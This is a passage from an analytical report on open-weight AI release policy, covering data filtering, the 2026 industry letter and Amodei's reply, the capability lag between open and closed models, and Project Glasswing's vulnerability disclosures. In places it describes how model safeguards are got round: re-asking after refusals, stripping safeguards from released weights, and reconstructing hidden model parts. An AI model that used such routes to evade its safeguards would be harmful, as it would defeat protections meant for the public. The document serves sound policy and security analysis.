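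Another weakness is that a model can use information it never learned in training. When O'Brien and colleagues put a relevant scientific abstract in the prompt, the filtered models answered questions about it well. Circuit breaking helped here, so it complements filtering, but none of the defences they tried survived retraining combined with supplied information. They observe that a person who can find the right passage can read it, so the model adds little. That argument is good for a single passage but less convincing for a model that can search hundreds of papers and combine them. Casper and colleagues know of no direct test of whether ignorance of a field makes a large model worse at such a search.

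Filtering training data works better against some dangers than others. Knowledge of how to handle a particular virus comes from a small part of the training text, so a developer can remove that part. A tendency to be abusive or to comply with harmful requests depends less on precise facts, and O'Brien and colleagues found that filtering out toxic text did not consistently make models harder to corrupt. Hacking is difficult for another reason, because people who repair software need much the same knowledge as people who attack it.

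If filtering did work on a highly capable model, the model would meet Kerckhoffs's requirement that it can fall into enemy hands without causing trouble. An enemy could read every weight and gain no dangerous knowledge, because the developer had never put it there. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that a company hosting a filtered model could keep the missing knowledge in a separate database and open it only to users it trusts, such as vaccine researchers. The database would play the part of the key, and the company could withdraw one user's access without changing the model for the others.

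Few developers report trying any of this. Casper and colleagues read the documentation for the most-downloaded model families that ten organisations released in 2025. Six of the ten mentioned selecting or filtering data for safety, some in only a sentence or two. Only OpenAI reported testing deliberately altered versions of its model, gpt-oss. None mentioned training a model to resist alteration. Some may have done more than they published, but customers and governments cannot rely on precautions they do not know about.

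According to Özcan and colleagues, the European Union's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, advises developers of both open and closed models to adopt technical safeguards before release. For open-weight models, it puts more emphasis on those safeguards, on clear documentation and on warning the people who build on the model, because the developer can hardly monitor misuse after release.

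Other methods might let developers keep some control over a model after release, or at least trace it. A developer could keep part of the model on its own servers so that nobody can run the whole model without it, but Casper and colleagues report that attackers can easily reconstruct a small hidden portion. A developer can also embed an identifying mark in the weights, though common modifications may make the mark undetectable. A durable mark would help an investigator learn which model a criminal had used, but it would not let the developer recall the copy.

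### Repairs at the hosting service and in the world

Many people who use open-weight models pay a cloud company to run them, and that company can filter requests and close accounts just as Anthropic can. Websites that distribute models can also remove versions made for harmful purposes, although Casper and colleagues note that platforms such as Hugging Face struggle to identify these reliably among the many models they host. These measures make misuse less convenient, but they do not affect someone who has already copied the files to a private computer.

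The remaining repairs are made outside the model, where the harm would occur. How well they work depends on the attacker's target.

| | Attacks on software | Telephone fraud with cloned voices | Biological harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main repair | Patch the flaw | Call back on a known number | Develop vaccines and treatments, and screen orders for DNA |
| Who has to act | The vendor, then each owner | Each company and household | Governments, drug companies and laboratories |
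| Likely time | Days to months | A day for a company, years for a population | Months to years |
| After the repair | The flaw is gone where owners have patched | Fraud goes on against people who have not changed their habits | Later victims may be protected, but earlier ones are not |

A software patch fully fixes a flaw wherever owners install it, and it also protects against attackers who use no model. Premise 3 then still holds in an altered form, because the fix is applied to the attacker's target instead of the model. Whether defenders can find and patch flaws as fast as attackers exploit them depends on how quickly models improve at hacking.

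Families are slow to adopt calling back to check who is speaking. But the losses from cloned voices are painful rather than catastrophic, and people learn from publicised cases, so society can tolerate a slow fix here better than it could in biology.

Release looks most dangerous in biology, because an attack may be much faster than the repair. Even with enormous public spending during the Covid-19 pandemic, US regulators authorised the first vaccine about eleven months after scientists had published the virus's genome, and producing and distributing enough doses took much longer. Özcan and colleagues recommend more rigorous screening of orders for synthetic DNA, which would block one route to a dangerous virus whichever model a customer had used. Screening suits an irreversible release better than a vaccine does, because it can begin before an attack, while scientists can develop a vaccine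 only afterwards. It helps only if suppliers everywhere adopt it and attackers cannot bypass them.

The danger from old weights also changes with time. An attacker who can get a better model will have little use for last year's. An old model becomes less useful against well-maintained software, because defenders can use newer models to find and patch the flaws it would have found. Equipment that nobody maintains stays just as vulnerable. Age reduces the danger less in biology. If a model could help someone make a dangerous virus in 2026, the same copy could do so in 2036 unless vaccines, screening or other defences had improved. If a newer model became available elsewhere, the old one would matter less, but only because the same help had become easier to get.

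### The industry letter and Amodei's reply

These questions became a political dispute in July 2026. According to Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban*, the release of the Chinese model Kimi K3 had alarmed American companies because it came close to the best American models at a fraction of the cost. The US administration was considering action, including sanctions against Chinese laboratories accused of distillation (training one model on another's answers).

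The companies responded with the letter of 24 July, Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026). Willison (2026), in *Open letters about AI development*, counted 235 signatories by early August, and Microsoft later put the number at more than 270. Much of the letter concerns competition, cost and customers' control of their own data. Its safety argument is that closed models can be breached or misused, or can "fail in ways that outsiders cannot detect". The signatories add that open-source software had shown that "transparency can be more secure than obscurity", and that open models let many teams find and fix vulnerabilities.

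The signatories also admit that released weights are beyond the developer's control and that modified versions are difficult to trace or reverse. They respond that defenders need models comparable to those attackers use. They do not explain how a fix found by one team would affect a copy held by someone who does not want the fix. Their claim about many teams fixing vulnerabilities is reasonable for organisations that repair their own copies, but it does not address the risk they concede.

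Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, replied three days after the letter. He denied ever having advocated a ban and called open-weight models without dangerous capabilities a public good. His main worry was that authoritarian governments would build the most powerful models, whether or not they published them. He worried secondarily that people might misuse powerful models for cyberattacks or biological attacks, or that the models themselves might have serious faults. Open weights potentially increase that risk, he wrote, because developers can hardly apply safeguards or monitor use, and "once weights are released they cannot be withdrawn". But he thought that banning American businesses from using open models would not help, because legitimate American businesses were unlikely to be the ones he feared.

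Amodei asked instead for tighter controls on chip exports, action against large-scale distillation, and compulsory safety tests for all sufficiently capable models, open and closed. Less capable models, such as those from universities and small companies, would be exempt. He read the letter as asserting that open weights necessarily make safeguards easier to develop and that wide access necessarily helps defenders more than attackers, and he rejected both claims. The signatories had been slightly more cautious, writing that openness "may be" one of the most important paths to safety. Amodei was also tentative, but thought the opposite at least as likely. He gave biology as his main example, comparing the time needed to weaponise a virus with the years needed to defend a population.

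Both sides have commercial reasons for their positions. Anthropic sells access to hosted models, and Axios reports that David Sacks, a White House adviser, was among those who accused it of using safety to protect its business. The signatories include companies that sell chips and computing to people who run open models. The sides do not split entirely by business model, however, because Google and OpenAI, Anthropic's main rivals in hosted models, signed after first holding back.

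Both sides appeal to evidence, but the signatories want protections tied to "real and demonstrated harms", while Amodei wants tests before release. Waiting for harm can be defensible for a hosted model, because the provider can respond when harm appears. With open weights, it is too late to withdraw the model by the time harm is demonstrated. A developer can host a model this year and publish its weights next year, but not the reverse, so uncertainty is a reason to test first and publish later.

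Testers can more easily show that a model has a dangerous capability than that it lacks one, and Casper and colleagues cite work in which a little further training greatly improved what a model could do. A test of an open model therefore has to include altered versions of it. OpenAI did this for gpt-oss, training it under controlled conditions to perform malicious tasks, and concluded that it was not substantially more dangerous than other available models. Özcan and colleagues object that a standard based on other available models changes whenever another company releases something stronger. Amodei says that testing would have to be global, including China, to be effective. He thinks limited cooperation on biological weapons may be possible because China would also suffer from them. Without such cooperation, compulsory tests in the United States would cover only American releases.

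The letter's point about undetected failures also deserves a direct answer, which Amodei didn't give. A provider can correct a hosted model only if somebody notices the fault and the provider admits it. Outsiders with the weights can check a developer's account themselves. Compulsory testing by independent experts would meet part of this objection if they could publish their findings.

Providers can also lose control of closed weights through theft. WannaCry spread using a hacking tool that the US National Security Agency had kept secret until unknown people obtained it and published it in April 2017. If thieves took the weights of a hosted model, its provider, like the developer of an open model, would be unable to recall them, and defenders might still lack a copy. Secrecy therefore preserves the option of recall only while the provider's security holds.

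### Withdrawal as a power over users

Anthropic could repair Fable 5 because it hosted the model and could withdraw it, but this also meant that its customers lost access with almost no warning. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says the order arrived at 5.21 pm on 12 June, three days after the model's release, and forbade access by any foreign national, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. The order did not formally apply to Americans, but the company could not reliably check its users' nationality, so it switched off Fable 5 and the less restricted Mythos 5 for everybody.

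According to AM.ee's Estonian report *USA käsib Anthropicul välismaalased parimatest AI mudelitest eemal hoida*, existing sessions with Fable 5 ended in errors, and Anthropic advised developers to move to other models. Kanishka Narayan, the British minister for AI, said the pause had affected customers in Britain as well as the United States, and raised the question of technological sovereignty, meaning a country's control over the technology it relies on. Anthropic complied, but argued that such a minor finding should not lead to the recall of a commercial model, and that the same standard could halt new releases across the industry.

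Anthropic also disputed that the suspension prevented much harm. It tested other models, including some of its own older ones and Moonshot's Kimi K2.7, and reported that many could find the same vulnerabilities and that every one it tried could produce the same demonstration of an exploit. All of these models stayed available while Fable 5 was off. The government had given no details of its concern in its letter, so outsiders could not easily judge between the two accounts, and they could not test Fable 5 themselves while it was off.

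The dispute ended in a negotiated settlement, which Bove (2026) describes as a fragile truce in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*. Washington had meanwhile asked OpenAI to limit its new GPT-5.6 to vetted partners, according to *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026). Limiting access at the start is less disruptive than recalling a model that people have begun to depend on, but it gives the government similar influence over who may use it.

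Willison links the industry letter to the suspension of Fable 5, and thinks it was reasonable for the signatories to worry afterwards about official limits on open models. The suspension supports their warning that a few closed models create single points of failure. Nobody can remotely switch off a downloaded model, which protects a criminal with a copy as much as a hospital in another country.

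Rules about recall could reduce the disruption to users while still allowing faulty models to be repaired. A government could be required to give its reasons to an independent body, and a recall order could expire unless that body renewed it. If a fault is minor, the provider could keep the service running while it prepared a new filter. Users can also protect themselves by keeping a backup. A company that handles bookings for clinics and sorts urgent messages with a hosted model could keep a smaller downloaded model in reserve. The smaller model might sort messages less well, but a model without hazardous capabilities would be good enough for the job, and the clinics could keep working if the hosted one were suddenly withdrawn.

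## Who is delayed when a model is withheld

While Fable 5 was switched off, Anthropic argued that the suspension prevented little, because models that could find the same vulnerabilities stayed available. This is the current version of Premise 1. If determined attackers will get an equivalent anyway, withholding a model mainly delays honest people. Whether it does depends on who the attackers are, how long they would need to get an equivalent, and what the release is compared with.

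### Marginal risk

Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, build their assessment of open models on this comparison. Marginal risk is the harm a release adds beyond what people could already do with other available means, such as web search, older software or hosted models. A model that describes a dangerous virus adds little if an encyclopaedia describes it equally well. Kapoor and colleagues adapted threat modelling from computer security and set out six steps for assessing any particular misuse:

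1. Identify the threat, including who would misuse the model, with what resources and how.
2. Describe the risk that exists without open models.
3. Describe the defences that exist without open models.
4. Look for evidence that open models add to the risk, given those defences.
5. Ask how easily defenders could counter the added risk, perhaps by using open models themselves.
6. State the uncertainties and assumptions.

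"On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models" assesses the marginal risk of open models in two cases. It judged the risk low in 2024 for automated searches for software vulnerabilities, because attackers already had tools for this, there was no evidence that criminals had succeeded with open models, and defenders could run the same searches on their own systems. It judged the risk considerable for fake sexual images of real people. Open image models let amateurs make pictures of a particular person, which otherwise takes skill with photo-editing software, and many of these models run on a laptop or a phone.

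Kapoor and colleagues stated that their judgement on hacking assumed defenders would keep better access to the best tools than attackers, and that more capable models would not greatly change the offence-defence balance. Anyone quoting their conclusion in 2026 should check whether those assumptions still hold.

Kapoor and colleagues also reviewed seven earlier studies of misuse and found the analysis incomplete in six. They concluded that these studies did not demonstrate added risk, which does not mean there was none. They acknowledged that their framework does not weigh a release's benefits against its risks and cannot account for misuses nobody has thought of.

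### A baseline that rises with each release

The answer to step 4 depends on the baseline, and each release changes the baseline for the next one. Suppose the most dangerous model that anyone can download scores 40 on some scale of usefulness to criminals. A developer wants to publish a model that scores 45, and its reviewers conclude that the release adds only 5. Some months later another developer compares its model, which scores 50, with the one that scores 45, and its reviewers also conclude that the release adds only 5. After ten such releases the public has a model that scores 90. Every review was accurate, but nobody decided whether the total increase from 40 to 90 was acceptable.

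Expected releases can have the same effect as actual ones. Five companies might each have a model that scores 60 when the best downloadable model scores 40. If each expects the others to publish, each can say that its own release would add nothing, and all five then publish. If all five had held back, the best downloadable model would still score 40.

For this reason Shevlane and Dafoe want researchers to ignore both the likelihood that someone else will soon publish the same thing and the argument that a publication adds only a little to the existing literature. They want each researcher to ask instead, "what decision would I want rolled out across the whole field?"

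No one can make the whole field follow the answer to Shevlane and Dafoe's question. If a comparable model is already on thousands of private computers, a developer that withholds its own protects hardly anybody and deprives honest users of the benefits. Kapoor and colleagues' comparison describes that situation correctly. Shevlane and Dafoe's question is more useful while few developers can build such a model and each is influenced by what the others do. Reviewers could use both, since Kapoor and colleagues allow comparisons with hypothetical baselines. A review could report what a release adds to the models available today and to those available on some fixed earlier date.

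Moonshot's rule for releasing models depends on how capable other models are. *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model*, in The Indian Express, reports that the company announced Kimi K3.1 Pro in October 2026 and said it had removed hacking material from the model's training. On Moonshot's own hacking test the model scored 81.0 per cent, compared with 90.5 for a similar version without these measures, but still did better than its predecessor. Nobody outside the company had verified the figures. Moonshot said it aimed not to publish weights that would "extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability". If that frontier includes hosted models, Moonshot can publish anything up to the level of the strongest hosted system, and the limit rises whenever OpenAI or Anthropic improves its own. The rule would also treat a capability that a provider monitors the same as one that anybody can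 download.

### How far open models trail closed ones

In *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published in July 2026, Britain's AI Security Institute reported that recent open-weight models performed about as well at hacking as closed models released four to seven months earlier. For open-weight models released between January and September 2025, the gap had been six to ten months.

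The lower figure comes from 70 short tasks, ranging from exercises for people with a technical background to problems that need ten years' experience. Each model had five attempts at each task. GLM-5.2, an open-weight model released in June 2026, matched the best closed models of February. The higher figure comes from simulated computer networks, including "The Last Ones", a company network of about 20 machines. The attack has 32 steps, which AISI thinks a human expert would need about 20 hours to complete. GLM-5.2 got as far as Claude Opus 4.5, a model nearly seven months older.

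AISI considers the network results weaker evidence because it has few such networks. The networks also have no active defenders. AISI probably underestimated the open models slightly, since it did not adapt its set-up to get the most out of them. On the other hand, the range covers only the leading open models. Another open model, DeepSeek V4-Pro, did worse on "The Last Ones" than a closed model that was seven months older and not among the best at hacking.

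Measurements of general ability give similar figures. The research organisation Epoch AI combines many tests into one index. In May 2026, its *Open-weight models* put the average lag since January at four months, while an earlier Epoch AI estimate was three. The lag varies with the test, and open models were about seven months behind on one that involves assembling IKEA furniture from photographs. Public tests may also understate the gap. *How far behind are open models*, a post on the forum LessWrong, found that it was almost twice as large on private benchmarks as on public ones. The post cautioned that private tests may overstate the gap, because testers often run open models through outside hosting companies, which may not run them at their best.

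The newest figures are from December 2026. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) used a different general index and counted the days between the first time a public closed model reached a score and the release of open weights that matched it. Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when Moonshot published its weights on 4 November. By 3 December the gap had grown to 93 days because no better open model had been released. The best American open model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind.

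A general index can be a poor guide to a particular danger. On Raschka's index the earlier Kimi K3 was 95 days behind when its weights came out. AISI and its American counterpart, CAISI, tested the same model's hacking ability in July. Their *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that it completed "The Last Ones" in one of ten attempts, while the two best closed models did so in six and seven. The testers also asked it to write exploits for 41 known flaws in the part of the Chrome browser that runs web pages' code. It never gained full control of the target, whereas the best closed models did so for 20 of the 41 on average. A criminal attacking a small, badly defended network could therefore get some help from downloading the model, but one trying to turn a browser flaw into full control would get much less.

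Closed models have also improved since AISI published its figure. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reports that in December two OpenAI models, GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra, broke into a much better protected simulated network in every run they completed. GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model from earlier in the year, failed every time. The testers had disabled the models' safeguards, and no human defenders were responding. AISI had warned in July that its figure was not a prediction of how soon open models would match the latest advances in closed ones.

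### From a lag to an attacker's delay

AISI describes the lag as time for defenders with the best closed models to prepare before similar abilities become available without the same safeguards. That is a reasonable use of the figure for planning, but a four-month lag between models does not mean that withholding a model delays an attacker by four months.

Some attackers wait less, since they may steal the weights, train their own model on a hosted model's answers, buy access through an intermediary, or get past the hosted model's safeguards on the day it appears. Others wait longer, because they cannot use what they download. Commey notes that Moonshot recommends at least 64 specialised processors for running Kimi K3, so for most people running the model is much harder than downloading it. But a cheaper model may reach attackers who could never have paid for a better one. At advertised prices,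 a long run on one of AISI's networks cost roughly $85 with the closed Opus models but $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro.

An attacker also needs a model good enough for his purpose, which may be far less capable than the best one. If last year's open model can already do the job, withholding this year's does not delay him. If only the newest closed models can do it, he is delayed from their release until an open model can do that particular job, regardless of how models score on general indexes.

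The lag also depends on developers' decisions about whether to publish, which it is supposed to inform. Without K3.1 Pro, the gap on 3 December would have been as long as 177 days rather than 93, if no other open model lay between it and Ergo. One company's decision to publish therefore shortened the lag by up to 84 days. A developer that cites the short lag as a reason to publish is partly relying on other developers' decisions to publish, which is the reasoning Shevlane and Dafoe wanted to exclude.

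### Waiting times for each group

Commey replaces the single lag with a separate waiting time for each group of people. Sophisticated adversaries, such as state agencies and organised criminals, have the means to pursue a substitute. Opportunistic attackers have little skill and use whatever is easy to get. Defenders are scattered and include volunteers who maintain free software, small companies and public services. The company that sells the clinics' booking software will not steal weights or buy access from a shady intermediary, so it may well wait longer than a criminal who does both.

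Commey assumes that adversaries' and defenders' waiting times are exponentially distributed, so a group's chance of getting a substitute in the next week is the same however long it has already waited. The rate λ determines the whole distribution, and the average wait is 1/λ years. The rates of independent routes add. If a criminal group would get a comparable model by download at a rate of 3 a year and by theft or purchase at a rate of 1 a year, its overall rate is 4 a year and its average wait is three months.

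In Commey's illustrative baseline, the rate is λ<sub>S</sub> = 0.95 for sophisticated adversaries, an average wait of just over a year, and λ<sub>D</sub> = 0.70 for defenders, an average of about 1.4 years. Years of access count for less the further away they are, at a discount rate ρ of 0.35. A group that gets a substitute at time T then has e<sup>−ρT</sup>/ρ discounted years of access. Averaging over all possible waiting times gives

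A = λ / [ρ(λ + ρ)]

In the baseline, A is 2.09 discounted years of access for the adversaries and 1.90 for the defenders. If the developer published the weights immediately, each group would have 1/ρ, or 2.86. Withholding the model therefore reduces the adversaries' access by 0.77 discounted years and the defenders' by 0.95. Because A rises with λ, withholding gives sophisticated adversaries more access than defenders exactly when they find substitutes faster (λ<sub>S</sub> > λ<sub>D</sub>).

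This confirms part of what advocates of release say, but it concerns access and not harm. The adversaries in the baseline still wait a year on average, and some attacks may never happen as a result. The calculation also leaves out the opportunistic attackers, who have almost no chance of finding a substitute. Commey's rates give the following picture one year after a developer decides to withhold a model:

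| Group | Has a substitute anyway | Gains access only if the developer publishes |
|---|---|---|
| Sophisticated adversaries | 61% | 39% |
| Defenders | 50% | 50% |
| Opportunistic attackers | Almost none | Almost all |

Publishing a model helps opportunistic attackers most, defenders less, and sophisticated adversaries least. This is Shevlane and Dafoe's Goldilocks zone with the effect of time added. Whether the extra defence is worth the extra misuse depends on how much good or harm each group does with the model, which waiting times do not measure.

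The comparison reverses if defenders find substitutes faster than adversaries do. If adversaries find them at a rate of 0.2 a year and defenders at 1.5, publishing adds 82 percentage points to the adversaries' chance of having the capability after a year, but only 22 to the defenders'. A provider can move towards this situation without publishing the model, by giving more defenders access to its hosted model, and doing it faster. Publishing can also help adversaries more if the capability is more useful for attack than for defence. In an example from Commey, adversaries find substitutes four times as fast as defenders, but publishing still helps them more because the model is five times as useful to them.

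The argument for release is clearest when a hostile state has already built or stolen a comparable model, because withholding another one leaves that state's abilities unchanged and may deprive defenders of it. Commey concludes that restriction is then justified only if the misuse by other people and the permanent losses it prevents outweigh what defenders give up.

Defenders can lose time even when they have an account with a provider, as Hugging Face found when hosted models refused to help after the July break-in. Commey suggests that operators of critical systems keep their own vetted model for such emergencies, or arrange special access with a provider in advance. Neither option would require a developer to publish its most dangerous model.

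### The chance that a head start works

Let τ be the length of a defender-first window. Project Glasswing, Anthropic's limited early access to Mythos, resembles the start of one. Defenders gain a head start only if they deploy their protection before the adversary finds a substitute and before the window closes. Commey assumes that the defenders' deployment time is also exponentially distributed, with rate μ.

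To calculate the chance of success, consider each moment t in the window. The density of deployments at that moment is μe<sup>−μt</sup>, and the probability that the adversary still has no substitute is e<sup>−λt</sup>. Multiplying the two and adding up over the whole window gives

P = [μ/(μ + λ)] × (1 − e<sup>−(μ+λ)τ</sup>)

The first factor is the chance that the defenders would beat the adversary if the window never closed. The second is the chance that either side wins before the window closes.

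Suppose that, on average, the defenders need two years to deploy their protection (μ = 0.5) and the adversary needs three months to find a substitute (λ = 4), and that the window lasts one year. The first factor is 0.5/4.5, or 0.111, and the second is 1 − e<sup>−4.5</sup>, or 0.989, so the chance of a head start is about 0.110. If the window never closed, the chance would rise only to 0.111, because the adversary is eight times as fast as the defenders.

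In Commey's baseline the defenders need less than five months on average (μ = 2.5), the adversary's rate is 0.95, and the best window is 1.72 years. The first factor is now 2.5/3.45, or 0.725, and the second is 0.997, so the chance is about 0.72. The following table adds some other combinations:

| μ | λ | Window | Chance of a head start |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 4 | 1 year | 0.11 |
| 0.5 | 4 | 2 years | 0.11 |
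| 1 | 4 | 1 year | 0.20 |
| 2.5 | 0.95 | 3 months | 0.42 |
| 2.5 | 0.95 | 1 year | 0.70 |
| 2.5 | 0.95 | 1.72 years | 0.72 |
| 2.5 | 3 | 4 months | 0.38 |

When the adversary is fast, doubling the length of the window does not improve the defenders' chance of success, while doubling their speed nearly doubles it. The last row shows an adversary with no other route, who waits four months on average for a comparable download, with a window of the same length. Even defenders working at the speed Commey's baseline assumes would fail more often than they succeeded.

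The formula describes one typical deployment. It assumes that no chosen defender leaks the model, that patches work, and that defenders outside the chosen group have no protection until the public release. Commey recommends tying the end of a window to concrete results, such as tested patches and help for organisations that cannot install them alone, rather than to a fixed date.

### Which policy comes out best

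Commey then compares four policies: controlled access, in which the developer keeps the weights and offers a hosted or restricted service; a defender-first window; immediate release of the weights with safeguards; and immediate release with minimal restrictions. For each policy he adds up the benefits and harms over time, including misuse by opportunistic attackers and a one-off penalty for weights that nobody can take back. The units are arbitrary, so only the differences between policies matter.

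He also repeated the comparison for 2,048 combinations of thirteen inputs, including the speed of substitution, the amount of opportunistic misuse and the size of the benefits from release. He did this with his reference ranges for the inputs, then repeated this with narrower and wider ranges.

| Policy | Score in the baseline | Best policy, reference ranges | Best policy, wide ranges |
|---|---|---|---|
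| Defender-first window | −1.067 | 31.3% | 23.7% |
| Open weights with safeguards | −1.112 | 43.6% | 33.4% |
| Controlled access | −1.459 | 18.3% | 32.3% |
| Open weights, minimal restrictions | −1.955 | 6.8% | 10.6% |

A window narrowly comes first in the baseline, while releasing weights with safeguards comes first most often across the reference ranges. With the same method, controlled access comes first in 7.7 per cent of cases using the narrow ranges and 32.3 per cent using the wide ones. Someone could therefore quote these results selectively to support any of the first three policies.

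The percentages count how often a policy wins among combinations that Commey chose, so they are not probabilities. He says that the inputs are illustrative and not estimated from data. Nobody has measured how quickly sophisticated adversaries obtain substitutes, how quickly defenders turn access into working protection, or how many attackers a release would newly enable. The optimal window of 1.72 years is close to the two-year maximum he allowed, so he warns against reading it as a recommendation. He also fixed the order of the policies' benefits, so that open weights were always at least as beneficial as controlled access. This assumption favours release.

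The calculation is more informative about which inputs matter. When Commey moved from the slowest to the fastest quarter of his range for how quickly adversaries find a substitute, the share of cases in which controlled access won fell from 25.3 to 12.9 per cent. When he moved from the lowest to the highest quarter for opportunistic misuse, that share rose from 2.5 to 38.2 per cent. Premise 1 is about the first input. Evidence that hostile states will soon have an equivalent model doesn't show how many amateurs would misuse a released one, and that number affects the result more in this exercise.

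Commey also tried assuming that both groups need time to put a published model to use. In his baseline, immediate release with safeguards then beat a window only when defenders put the model to use sooner than sophisticated adversaries did. A hospital that needs nine months to approve a model gains little from downloading it on the day of its release.

### Why removable safeguards may still help

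Some open models have weak safeguards even before anyone alters the weights. When DeepSeek V4-Pro declined some of AISI's hacking tasks, the testers simply asked again a few times. UK AISI and CAISI found that Kimi K3's safeguards did not prevent it from attempting attacks. Anyone with the weights can also remove the safeguards, so including them in open models may seem pointless.

Commey disagrees, because the people who can remove safeguards are mostly not the people safeguards deter. He assumes that sophisticated adversaries remove them with no effort or expense, but a teenager who wants to break into a classmate's account may give up after a refusal, or may not know that the safeguards can be removed.

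Safeguards also get in the way of honest users, such as a security tester whose model refuses to examine an exploit. Commey's illustrative figures are that safeguards deter 62 per cent of opportunistic misuse and reduce the value of defensive use by 13 per cent. If one leaves aside other benefits and permanent losses, safeguards are worthwhile when

0.62 × (harm from opportunistic misuse) > 0.13 × (harm that defenders prevent with the model)

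On these figures, safeguards are worthwhile once opportunistic misuse does about a fifth as much harm as defensive use prevents. A model that amateurs rarely misuse may be better without them, since they would mostly inconvenience defenders.

The 62 per cent figure is the weak point, because once one skilled person removes the safeguards and posts the altered copy, amateurs can download it, just as they can use an exploit somebody else wrote. The deterrent effect therefore depends on how easily casual users can find altered copies, and on whether they can run them without a hosting company, which may refuse to offer them. Small models can run on a laptop, so their users don't need a hosting company.

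To measure this effect, evaluators would have to observe ordinary people with harmful requests and count how many give up, and separately count how often legitimate users abandon their work. Commey recommends estimating both before a release. Tests in which experts try to get past a model's refusals do not measure the effect.

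## Models that find software vulnerabilities

Commey had to assume how quickly defenders turn early access to a model into protection. Defenders got such early access in practice on 7 April 2026, when Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview. The company reported that the model had found thousands of serious vulnerabilities, including some in every major operating system and web browser. Anthropic did not plan to offer the model to the public, and gave access to selected defenders under a programme called Project Glasswing.

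Coordinated disclosure applies more directly to such a model than to a text generator. Every flaw that Mythos finds is an ordinary software vulnerability, which somebody can usually patch. A developer can also run the model first to find out which vendors to warn, then report the flaws to them. Glasswing does this on a large scale.

### Early access to Mythos and early notice of a bug

Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) names eleven outside partners, among them Apple, Google, Microsoft, the Linux Foundation and the bank JPMorganChase. More than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software also got access. They would run the hosted model on their own systems and on free software. Anthropic promised them up to $100 million in usage and gave $4 million to organisations that support free software. It expected similar abilities to spread soon to people who would not use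 them responsibly, and wanted defenders to start first.

The plan resembles coordinated disclosure but differs from it at almost every step. A third case is GLM-5.3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai. According to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026), Z.ai announced in August that it would hold back the weights for two weeks because the model was so capable at finding and exploiting flaws.

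| Step | A reported vulnerability | Mythos Preview | GLM-5.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who comes first | The vendor | About 50 organisations, later about 200 | Vetted security partners |
| What they get | Details of one flaw | Use of a hosted model that looks for flaws | A chance to evaluate the model |
| What they do | Write a patch | Search their code and patch what they find | Test its safety |
| What ends the wait | A patch or a fixed date | Better safeguards, with no date | Two weeks |
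| What the public gets | Details of a flaw that users can patch | Other models, with safeguards | The weights |

A disclosure deadline works because the vendor cannot move it. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026), published on 2 June, announced about 150 new partner organisations in more than 15 countries, including suppliers of power, water and healthcare. Anthropic set no date for a wider release, so the partners' only deadline was its forecast that many other companies would have comparable models within six to twelve months, perhaps without safeguards.

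Unlike disclosure, Glasswing also did not end in publication. Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public in June, but kept the less restricted Mythos models for approved users. In October it expanded its Cyber Verification Program to three tiers of access for security professionals and moved the members of Glasswing into one of them, which made the temporary restriction permanent. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, an article in the education company DeepLearning.AI's newsletter *The Batch*, contrasts this with the temporary restriction by Z.ai, whose weights are now free to download.

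Schneier warned in 2001 that CERT created a privileged group by telling paying subscribers about flaws before everybody else. Glasswing raises the same worry, because a small software company could not join and a rival of one of the partners might reasonably resent being left out. Anthropic suggested that an independent body could eventually take over such projects.

The plan also leaves out the company that sells the clinics' booking software, for a different reason. Anthropic can search free software because anyone may read it, but its *Coordinated vulnerability disclosure for Claude-discovered vulnerabilities* limits searches of closed software to cases where it has authorisation. Free components inside the booking program may get patches through Glasswing. Unless the company gets access to a suitable model and runs it, nobody will look for the missing check in the company's own code.

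### What Anthropic found and what maintainers patched

Six weeks after the launch, Anthropic reported in a progress update, also titled *Project Glasswing* (2026), that the partners had found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities of high or critical severity. The internet company Cloudflare had found 2,000 bugs, 400 of them rated high or critical. Mozilla had found and fixed 271 vulnerabilities in one version of Firefox, over ten times as many as it found in an earlier version with Anthropic's previous best model.

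Anthropic also searched more than 1,000 free software projects itself. It sends many of the findings to outside security firms, which reproduce each flaw, judge its severity and write a report for the software's maintainers. It sends others straight to the maintainers, sometimes because they ask for unchecked findings. Anthropic publishes running totals, and Coopersmith (2026) copied the first set in May in *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard*. The latest totals are as of 2 November (Anthropic, 2026).

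| | 22 May | 2 November |
|---|---|---|
| Possible flaws found | 23,019 | 37,966 |
| Reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Projects that received reports | 281 | 680 |
| Patched | 97 | 629 |
| Share of reports patched | 6% | 12% |

The outside firms had checked 6,376 findings by November and confirmed 94 per cent of them, so most of the models' findings are real. However, 3,225 of the 5,087 reports went to maintainers without that check, and some may be false. The two columns are also not strictly comparable, because the November figures cover other Claude models as well as Mythos and, according to Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026), exclude many reports that the company had stopped counting as duplicates.

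Even so, the number of reported flaws without a patch tripled between the two dates, from about 1,500 to about 4,500. Maintainers received about 150 reports and released about 23 patches a week. At that rate of patching, they would need almost four years to clear the backlog, even if Anthropic sent no more reports. The real backlog is probably somewhat smaller, because maintainers will reject some reports and may fix other flaws without telling anyone. But a patch counts as soon as the maintainer releases it, and users who have not installed it remain exposed.

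Anthropic reported in May that a serious bug found by Mythos takes two weeks to patch on average, but at the time maintainers had patched only 75 of the 530 serious flaws reported to them. The average covers only finished patches, so it leaves out the flaws that are still open, which are likely to be the slow ones. If maintainers fix three bugs out of ten in two weeks each and the other seven are still open after two months, the average is two weeks, but the typical bug has waited at least two months. Nobody has published the most important figure, which is how long maintainers took to patch half of all the flaws reported in a given month.

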